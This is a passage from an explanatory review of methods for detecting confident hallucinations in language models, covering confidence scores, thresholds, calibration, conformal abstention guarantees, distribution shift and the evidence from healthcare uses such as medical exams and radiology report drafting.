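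Repeated errors may become a larger share of the total as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much less common in larger models, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. If this trend continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors. Tan and colleagues didn't establish what caused the repeated errors, so we can't tell from their results which signal works best for learned falsehoods and which for reasoning mistakes.

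### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The *HACK* study looks at errors a model makes on questions it can otherwise answer correctly. To find these questions, the researchers gave each model three worked examples and asked every question six times, once choosing the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. They counted an answer as known if all six replies matched the reference. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B met this standard on roughly two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of Google searches.

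The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions, which were requests for accuracy, imitations of a hesitant user, or ordinary requests for help. The models now got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong.

To check that the models knew the answers, the researchers used steering, which shifts a model's activations in the direction typical of correct answers. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so it should help mainly when the model knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though steering left most of both uncorrected.

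They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold T that produced the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of wrong and correct answers:

$$T = \arg\min_t \big[\,\#(\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t) + \#(\text{correct answers with certainty} < t)\,\big]$$

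Using equal numbers made the threshold stricter, so fewer errors counted as certain. Still, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations despite knowledge were above it, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These errors also recurred across differently worded prompts more often than expected by chance.

The earlier paper *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range of 10% to 40% using two other introductions. One imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and the other described a weak student taking a test. About 20% of errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of errors by the chat version had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty scores for Gemma 2 27B's errors were as high as those for the 9B version's, or slightly higher.

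These percentages, which go up to 43%, are shares of the errors on questions the model had the knowledge to answer, not of all false answers. Llama had the knowledge to answer 31% of the Natural Questions dataset and got about 11% of those questions wrong when asked with realistic introductions. These errors cover about 3% of all questions, so even if 43% of them were made with certainty, those would make up only 1.4% of all questions. Llama failed every attempt on another 64% of the questions.

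The true share may also be somewhat lower because some of these "errors" are arguably correct. In one of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Gemma was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and answered "species richness". That is the standard term, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another example is a real mistake, in which Llama gave a probability of 0.98 to its answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas, when it gives off hydrogen chloride.

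*HACK* also compares how many confident errors different methods prevent. Prompting the model to reflect prevented the fewest, followed by methods that decline to answer when certainty is low, even though these certainty-based methods had performed well on hallucinations overall. Probes prevented the most, and raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved on the existing methods by another 1% to 5%.

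### Correct answers that look doubtful

Detectors also give low scores to correct answers. *HACK* found many correct answers with low certainty, even on questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six. An operator who raises the threshold to catch more high-confidence errors will therefore also flag more correct answers.

Some questions have several correct answers. Suppose a user asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and a model answers "Royalists" three times and "Parliamentarians" three times. All six answers are correct, but they form two groups of equal size. The semantic entropy is log 2, and the confidence score is only 1 − log 2 / log 6, or 0.61.

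*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures this effect with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer, one has several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. The study tested 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. The table shows how well four of the scores identify answers to reject, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect:

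| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores did worse when questions had several correct answers or when some of the questions were vague. Several correct answers made the models look too uncertain, which causes false alarms. When a question was vague, the models often answered as if it were clear, and the scores showed too little uncertainty. The study counted any such answer as wrong because the model should have asked what the user meant.

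Ambiguity can also cause false alarms. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who played Spiderman?" If the sampled answers name three actors, each may be right for a different film. A low score could then trigger a search or a refusal when the system only needs to ask which film the user means. The researchers try to detect ambiguity separately by having a model rewrite the question 20 times and measuring how much the versions differ in meaning. They don't study confident hallucinations.

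### Errors about a supplied text

The kind of error also affects which score works best when a prompt includes a document. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared scores on six open models with up to about 12 billion parameters. Some questions tested what the models remembered or asked about things that don't exist. For others, the prompt included a passage that lacked the answer, contradicted itself or conflicted with real-world facts.

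Semantic entropy was the best score when the models answered from memory, because their invented answers varied. It did poorly when they had a passage, because their wrong answers were often consistent. Scores based on attention worked better there. One of them computes a confidence cₜ for each token from its probability pₜ, the average attention aₜ to the prompt, and the confidence of the previous token:

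$$c_t = \alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the token's own probability and the confidence carried forward. The score falls when the model pays little attention to the prompt as it writes. On self-contradictory passages, this score had an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.47 for semantic entropy and 0.50 for perplexity. The researchers chose α using the same benchmarks, so 0.72 is probably somewhat too high.

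An operator who checks summaries of documents therefore shouldn't choose a score on the strength of its results on trivia questions.

### When is automated detection possible?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can, in principle, learn to recognise hallucination from examples. They assume a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector isn't told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood, and it succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on.

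A proof shows that a detector can tell whether a language model hallucinates only if it could also work out which of the possible worlds is real. For most collections of worlds, it can't. For example, if all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there could be a world k, for each number k, in which only the first k statements are true, and one further world in which they all are. A model that produces every statement hallucinates in every world except that last one, so the detector would have to work out whether the last world is the real one.

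If the detector keeps seeing only statement 1, it must eventually report hallucination, because this could be world 1. Statement 2 then appears, and the detector must eventually report hallucination again in case this is world 2. If this continues forever, every statement is true, but the detector has wrongly reported hallucination infinitely often. It fails because it sees only true examples, so it can't tell whether a missing statement is false or just hasn't appeared yet.

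Showing the detector false statements labelled as false removes this problem. If every statement eventually appears with a correct label of true or false, the detector can report hallucination as soon as the model produces a statement labelled false. This works for any countable collection of worlds.

Neither result applies directly to a confidence score. The theory is about whether a model ever hallucinates, while a score rates one answer. The theoretical detector also receives only the statements the model can produce, not their probabilities or the model's activations. Confidence scores use this extra information, so the negative result doesn't rule them out.

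The positive result is also limited, because it assumes perfect labels and unlimited time. In effect, the detector cannot flag a model until one of that model's own falsehoods appears on the list. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. Their result is therefore a reason to collect labelled errors, but it does not guarantee that a probe trained on a few thousand of them will detect new ones.

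The experiments suggest that confident errors are worth labelling. A random sample of graded answers may contain few of them, so a probe trained on it learns mostly from errors that simpler scores already catch. An operator can look for more confident errors by grading some of the answers with the highest confidence scores, as well as those the detector flags.

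## How does a score become a decision?

A confidence score is useful only if something happens when it is low. An operator has four main options:

- **Withhold the answer.** This suits automated systems, such as a program that fills in a database and can leave a field blank.
- **Say "I don't know".** The user learns that the question is still open and can look elsewhere.
- **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches and then checks or rewrites the answer, which takes time and can backfire if the documents are poor.
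- **Send it to a person.** This usually costs the most per answer, and the reviewer has to find the evidence because the score doesn't come with any.

An operator can combine these, for example by searching when a score is slightly low and calling in a person when it is very low.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false alarm, which is a flag on a correct answer. If the score s is calibrated, an answer is wrong with probability 1 − s. Letting it through has an expected cost of (1 − s)M, and flagging it has an expected cost of sF. Flagging is cheaper when:

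$$s < \tau = \frac{M}{M+F}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad.

This formula assumes that flagging a wrong answer costs nothing and prevents all the harm. Human review costs money whether or not the answer is wrong, and reviewers miss some errors. If a review costs R and catches a share q of errors, it is worthwhile when s is below 1 − R/(qM). For a $5 review and a $100 error, the threshold is 0.95 with a perfect reviewer and 0.90 with one who catches half the errors.

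If the score isn't calibrated, an operator can try different thresholds on graded answers, add up the penalties for the mistakes at each one, and keep the threshold with the lowest total.

### The same detector with more errors

Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. Its value depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. These are the results for 1,000 answers:

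| | 5% of answers wrong | 30% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 240 of 300 |
| Correct answers flagged | 190 of 950 | 140 of 700 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 230 (17%) | 240 of 380 (63%) |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 10 of 770 (1.3%) | 60 of 620 (9.7%) |

When 5% of the answers are wrong, a reviewer reads almost six flagged answers for every error found. When 30% are wrong, most flagged answers are wrong, but so are nearly one in ten unflagged answers. The detector's AUROC can be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

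If a missed error carries a penalty of 9 and a false alarm a penalty of 1, using the detector at the lower error rate gives a total penalty of 280, compared with 450 for letting every answer through. At the higher error rate the total is 680, only slightly less than the 700 for flagging every answer. If the penalty for a missed error were only 3, using the detector at the lower error rate would be worse than letting every answer through (220 compared with 150).

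### Recalibrating on graded answers

To recalibrate a score, an operator grades a sample of answers and fits a rule that turns raw scores into probabilities. One simple rule groups the answers by score and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its group.

Another method, which Kang and colleagues mention, is temperature scaling. For a single confidence score, it can take this form:

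$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/T}}$$

The operator chooses the constant T that best fits the graded answers. If T is 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC does too. Although T is called a temperature, it doesn't change how the model samples its answers.

Expected calibration error on new graded answers shows whether the correction works, but it can be 0 even when the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, reflects both calibration and that separation.

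Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. One detector scores them all at 0.80. Another gives 0.95 to 80 answers, of which 76 are correct, and 0.20 to the other 20, of which 4 are correct. Both have a calibration error of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.07 (lower is better).

### Accuracy against the share of questions answered

Selective answering means replying only when the score is high enough. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. An operator can plot accuracy against the share of questions answered to see how many questions the model would have to leave unanswered to reach a given accuracy.

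*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives such results for mathematics problems. A model solves each problem 16 times, and each solution counts as a vote for its answer. In the main version, a separate model grades the solutions, and better ones get more weight. The confidence score is the winning answer's share of the vote. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 1.7B had an accuracy of 72% when it answered every problem. Its accuracy rose to 87% when it answered 75% of them, 92% when it answered 63%, and 96% when it answered 47%.

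The curve rises only if the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. On HotpotQA, the scores barely separated the two, so refusing more questions brought little improvement. Filtering can also discard most of the answers, as it did for Gemini 1.0 Pro on NQ-Open.

### Methods that promise an error limit

Some methods choose a threshold that is meant to keep an error rate below a limit α. It matters which rate they limit. For the detector in the 1,000-answer example, three possible rates are:

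| Rate | 5% of answers wrong | 30% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers shown, out of all questions | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Wrong answers shown, out of answers shown | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Correct answers flagged, out of correct answers | 20% | 20% |

**Conformal abstention** originally limited wrong answers as a share of all questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, start with n questions that have known answers, called the calibration set. They choose the lowest threshold λ that satisfies:

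$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here k(λ) is the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at threshold λ. Adding 1 counts the next question as an error, to be safe. With 200 questions and a limit of 5%, the system can make at most nine errors on the calibration set. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, so the system has to refuse every question.

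The guarantee is that the system answers a new question wrongly with probability at most α. This probability is averaged over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a higher error rate.

In a test on TriviaQA with Google's early Gemini Pro model, the limit on wrong answers was 10% of all questions. Using the log-probability of the answer as the score, the system withheld 54% of its answers and answered 6.2% of all questions wrongly. This was within the limit, but about 14% of the answers it showed were wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the error rate among answers shown is more useful than the rate over all questions, since anyone can see whether the system has answered.

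*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) limits that rate directly. For each threshold on a fixed list, the method counts the errors among the accepted calibration answers and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. If 12 of 400 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 3%, but the 90% upper bound is about 4.4%. The method then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below α.

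The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure that the operator chooses. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the proof uses a stricter bound for each.

### An experiment with a 5% limit

Dong and Shinnou tested this on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. They split the questions randomly into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives averages over the splits where some threshold met the limit:

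| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Wrong among answers shown | Questions answered | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 23.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 29.9% | 99 |

Llama's error rate stayed within the limit, but about 70% of the answers it withheld were correct. For Vicuna, only one split had a valid threshold, and the error rate there was above 5%. This is still consistent with the guarantee, because a split with no valid threshold counts as a success.

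The experiment did not use the stricter bound for multiple thresholds, so the theorem as proved doesn't strictly cover these results. Answers also counted as correct if they were similar enough to the reference, so the limit applies to errors as judged by that rule.

### Limiting false alarms instead

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, limit the share of correct answers that the detector flags. They combine four scores based on repeated answers, with higher values meaning more uncertainty. The calibration set C contains only questions that the model reliably answers correctly. For each score, they compute a p-value, which is low if the new question looks unusually uncertain compared with that set:

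$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration questions with at least as high a score}}{1 + |C|}$$

The method sorts the four p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own cut-off. For a 10% false-alarm limit, the cut-offs are roughly 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small safety correction. P-values of 0.020, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.200 would trigger a flag because the third is below 0.036. Several moderately suspicious scores can therefore trigger a flag, just as one extreme score can.

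At a false alarm rate of 10%, the method caught 82% to 91% of hallucinations on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 57% to 71% on CoQA, where the model also has a passage to read. A single score did better than the combination in five of the eight tests, but it wasn't always the same score, and the combination avoided the worst results.

The formal guarantee doesn't cover these figures. The researchers say their 1,000 calibration questions were too few, and they adjusted the cut-offs empirically to reach 10%. They also used ROUGE-L labels, which can mark correct answers as wrong when they are worded differently. Even a valid limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed errors, and most flags can still be wrong. For example, if 5% of answers are wrong and a detector flags 90% of those along with 10% of the correct answers, only about a third of its flags are right.

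### When new questions differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that any order of the combined set is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of questions meet this condition. The model and its settings must also stay the same.

Gu and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They set thresholds on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and applied them to the harder problems in MATH. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions:

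| Model | 5% limit, GSM8K threshold | 10% limit, GSM8K threshold | 10% limit, reset on 25 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.3% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 15.0% | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 34.1% | 40.9% | 6.1% |

Qwen3 stayed within the limits, probably because it was about equally accurate on both sets. Gemma's error rate was almost seven times the 5% limit. Resetting the threshold on 25 graded MATH problems brought its error rate back within the limit, but Gemma then answered only 19% of the questions.

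A threshold set on harder questions can instead make a model refuse too many easier ones. With a 5% limit set on MATH, Gemma refused every GSM8K question, although it would have answered 91% of them correctly.

An average can also hide failures. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of language models used for decisions, a system with a 10% limit on its error rate averaged 6.4% under changed conditions, but it exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests and answered only 38% of the inputs.

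A system can satisfy almost any error limit by refusing to answer nearly every question, so operators may also want it to answer a minimum share of them. Liu and colleagues' method either certifies that a threshold meets both requirements or reports that it can't. When they calibrated it on SQuAD and applied it to NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it certified no threshold.

### When to reset the threshold

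A new model can produce the same score as the old one for different reasons. For example, if the new model reasons before answering, its token probabilities may be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 could push accuracy below the level it was meant to guarantee when the test claims came from a different source. The systems tested used retrieved documents, but closed-book thresholds also assume that the calibration data resemble the test data.

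A new prompt can change the length and wording of answers. If it asks for full sentences instead of names, sequence probabilities fall even when the facts are the same, and a threshold set for the old prompt flags too many answers.

**New users** may ask harder questions. Suppose an answer with a score of 0.9 really has a 90% chance of being correct when 5% of all answers are wrong. If the error rate rises to 30% and the scores of right and wrong answers are otherwise distributed as before, the same score means only a 53% chance:

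$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.70/0.30}{0.95/0.05} \approx 1.1$$

To notice such changes, an operator has to keep grading a random sample of the answers that pass, because reviewing only flagged answers can't reveal missed errors. The sample needs to be fairly large. Even if 300 sampled answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

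## Where would these detectors be used in healthcare, and how well do they work there?

Researchers have proposed closed-book detectors for four main uses in healthcare. They have tested the detectors on exam questions and stored patient data, but there seems to be no published prospective trial or documented use in patient care.

| Use | What a low score would trigger | What a missed error could do | Is the record in the prompt? | Stage |
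|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering patients' questions | A refusal, or advice to see a clinician | Lead a patient to stop a needed drug or delay care | No, only what the patient types | Tested, mostly on exam questions |
| Decision support for clinicians | A warning or a second opinion | Put a wrong diagnosis or treatment into the plan | Often | Proposed, and tested on exam questions |
| Drafting radiology reports | A discarded draft or a highlighted sentence | Hide a real finding or invent one | The image is | Tested on stored images |
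| Summarising records | Highlighted words for someone to check | Give a patient the wrong instructions after a hospital stay | Yes | Tested on 200 stored summaries |

When the prompt includes a medical record or image, many of the model's errors are claims that the material doesn't support rather than facts it recalled wrongly, so detection results from exam questions may not carry over to these tasks.

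### Answering patients' questions

*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes models that attributed a cough to the drug enalapril even though it began before the patient took the drug. Some recommended stopping it. A patient who did so without telling a doctor could lose a necessary treatment, and the real cause of the cough would remain. A chatbot could withhold this advice if a detector gave it a low score. But the models made the mistake by relying on a familiar association between a drug and its side effect, so they may well have been confident in their answers.

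Few studies test detectors on the long answers that patients would read. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* scores such answers by the model's token entropy on names and nouns. Experts separately rate the answers' accuracy. The paper treats entropy as a measure of how inaccurate an answer is, although it measures only the model's uncertainty. Focus, a similar keyword-based score, raised many false alarms on biographies.

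### Nine models take a medical exam

The most detailed evidence on medical knowledge comes from multiple-choice exams. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to answer with a letter and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the probability of the token for the chosen letter.

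The last two columns show how many answers were correct above and below the token-probability threshold that best separated right from wrong:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Correct above threshold | Correct below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
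| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability and 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence.)

Token probability was clearly better than stated confidence for every model. Stated confidence was often close to guessing because the models rarely gave a confidence below 80, whether they were right or wrong. Both signals worked better in the more accurate models.

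GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. Its threshold would flag about 28% of the answers and catch 87% of the errors, but two thirds of the flagged answers would be correct. The threshold rounds to 100%, so a fraction of a percentage point can separate a trusted answer from a doubtful one. The researchers also appear to have chosen the threshold using the same questions they report results for, which makes the figures slightly optimistic.

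The signal worked about as well on clinical questions as on basic science questions. It was much weaker for small models in Chinese. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Newer models may report their confidence more accurately. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 20 medical specialties. The average calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that difference may be noise. The researchers suggest that a low confidence score could trigger human review if the scores are well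 calibrated. They did not report how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones.

### Why multiple-choice questions flatter token probability

In a multiple-choice exam, the probability a model gives to the letter "C" covers every way of phrasing that option's diagnosis. In free text, the model might split that probability between "pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung".

Bentegeac and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, whose options always include the right answer. A patient's question has no such options and may leave out information the model needs. The researchers say that their findings may not apply to written answers. In their test, the perplexity of the whole reply did worse than the probability of the answer letter. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.77 with perplexity and 0.84 with the letter's probability.

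Access to token probabilities is another problem. The researchers had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided them at the time, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide them now.

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested free-text answers in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025). They took more than 1,600 questions from UK specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology, removed the answer options and had GPT-4o answer each question ten times. The questions came from a private database, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

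GPT-4o got only about half of the free-text questions right. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62 on them and semantic entropy 0.76. The multiple-choice questions came from different exams, so the drop from 0.87 isn't due only to the format, but it suggests that multiple-choice results may not hold for free text. Semantic entropy also did worse on longer answers, with an AUROC of 0.88 on those of fewer than 15 characters and 0.73 on those of more than 60.

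Three specialists also checked 105 questions, and with their grades the AUROC for semantic entropy rose to 0.97. That figure should be read with caution. For each question, the study graded both the answer with the lowest perplexity overall and the answer with the lowest perplexity in the largest group. When all ten answers form one group, these should be the same answer, yet the specialists marked 57% correct under the first method and 90% under the second. They may have judged the whole group in the second case. They also found that the program had grouped the answers properly for only 30% of the questions.

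*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also found that semantic entropy beat other single scores (sequence probability and two kinds of probe) on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. But the paper argues that semantic entropy is inadequate as the only basis for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

### Decision support for clinicians

Withholding doubtful medical answers is an old idea for this field. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* had Flan-PaLM, an early Google model, answer each US exam question 41 times and withheld an answer when too few of the samples agreed. When the system withheld 45% of its answers, accuracy on the remaining answers reached 82.5%. More recently, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", but this is a proposal,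 not a report of actual use. A healthcare company developed the uqlm toolkit but tested it on general questions.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* shows the errors a detector would face in clinical use, though it did not test a confidence score. It reviews 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model inside their record system in 2024. Physicians on the review panel found hallucinations in 50 encounters (3.4%), usually a misread acronym or drug name. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes.

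At least 65 of the encounters with harmful advice therefore contained no hallucination, so even a perfect hallucination detector would have missed them. Because hallucinations were rare, most flags would also be false alarms unless the detector had a very low false-positive rate.

Clinician oversight didn't prevent the harmful advice from getting through. Clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62% of the encounters, and they adopted harmful and helpful suggestions unevenly. In 118 encounters, however, the tool fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes.

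A diagnosis can also be uncertain because the record lacks evidence, however confident the model is. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models recognise this when given hospital records. The best unmodified model's accuracy at recognising uncertainty was 0.057, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for models trained for the task. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". A model can give the word "pneumonia" a probability of 0.9 when the patient's chance of having pneumonia is not 90%.

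*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends reporting the strength of the medical evidence separately from the model's confidence in its own work. When that confidence is low, the question would go to a person. The article adds that developers must validate the confidence signal first, and that a system that refers questions to people too readily could delay care.

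### Are medical errors mostly reasoning errors?

Detectors that look for uncertainty are best at catching guesses, but *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) suggests that many medical errors have another cause. It tested 11 models on seven tasks, and physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. A later review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, advises caution about the 64% figure because it comes from one study and dataset.

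Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. With such prompts, the best models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 97% accuracy, leaving fewer errors to detect. A median of 51.3% of responses from models trained specially on medical texts were free of hallucinations, compared with 76.6% for general models.

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't meant to detect systematic reasoning failures. But reasoning errors can also vary between attempts, and the physicians' audit doesn't show how often the errors recurred. In Penny-Dimri and colleagues' test, semantic entropy worked about as well on reasoning questions (0.77) as on factual ones (0.74).

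In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that recur. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes a drug that prevents clotting, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but this patient has no brain and so can't have one. In another, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a cuff that doesn't exist.

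The four best models got 48% to 52% of the questions right, and five physicians averaged 66%. To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and checked how often the answers agreed. All the leading models were overconfident by this measure. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 got 8 wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs.

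This result probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. The researchers designed the questions to mislead models, and they set the temperature to zero where they could, which makes repeated answers agree more. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may not be misled by many of these questions. Still, the study shows that a detector based on agreement can fail on questions a medical graduate should be able to answer.

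### Drafting radiology reports

A model that drafts a report has the image in its prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, sampled ten more reports for each chest X-ray and checked whether they repeated the findings in the draft. A program extracts the body parts and observations in each sentence and labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. If E is the set of labelled items in a sentence and Eₜ is the set in sampled report t, the sentence's confidence score is:

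$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|E \cap E_t|}{|E|}$$

If a sentence contains four items, and three sampled reports repeat four, two and none of them, its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5. A radiologist could check the lowest-scoring sentences first.

With RaDialog, a model built for this task, the lowest-scoring sentence was the least accurate in 82.9% of reports. The highest-scoring sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%, partly because the model repeated some false findings. A radiologist therefore couldn't safely skip high-scoring sentences. The method also can't flag a finding that the draft leaves out.

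A separate score measures confidence in each report as a whole. Discarding the 20% of reports with the lowest confidence raised average factual quality by 10%. This may overstate the benefit, because both the confidence score and the quality rating rely on the same automatic measure, GREEN. For X-rays showing pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the score's correlation with quality was 0.08, compared with 0.53 overall. The researchers think the model saw too few such cases in training.

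Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested short questions about images instead of full reports. GPT-4o answered each question 15 times, and the system rejected questions on which the answers varied too much. These are the results at the stricter of two thresholds:

| What GPT-4o had to identify | Correct if it answers everything | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
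|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 114 of 125 | 84.2% |
| Plane of the image | 71.2% | 105 of 125 | 79.0% |
| Organ | 69.6% | 75 of 125 | 77.3% |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 11 of 125 | 36.4% |
| Diagnosis, from a second dataset | 34.0% | 29 of 206 | 48.3% |
| All questions | 51.7% | 334 of 706 | 76.3% |

Most of the overall improvement comes from rejecting the harder kinds of question. If accuracy within each kind had stayed the same, the change in the mix alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 69%. The system rejected 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, which matter most to a patient, and most of the 11 answers it kept were wrong. With GPT-4.1, filtering lowered accuracy on these questions from 12.8% to 9.7%.

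Overall, GPT-4.1 rose from 54.8% to about 68% while answering 499 questions. (The paper's abstract says 63.8%, but this doesn't match its results for the two datasets.)

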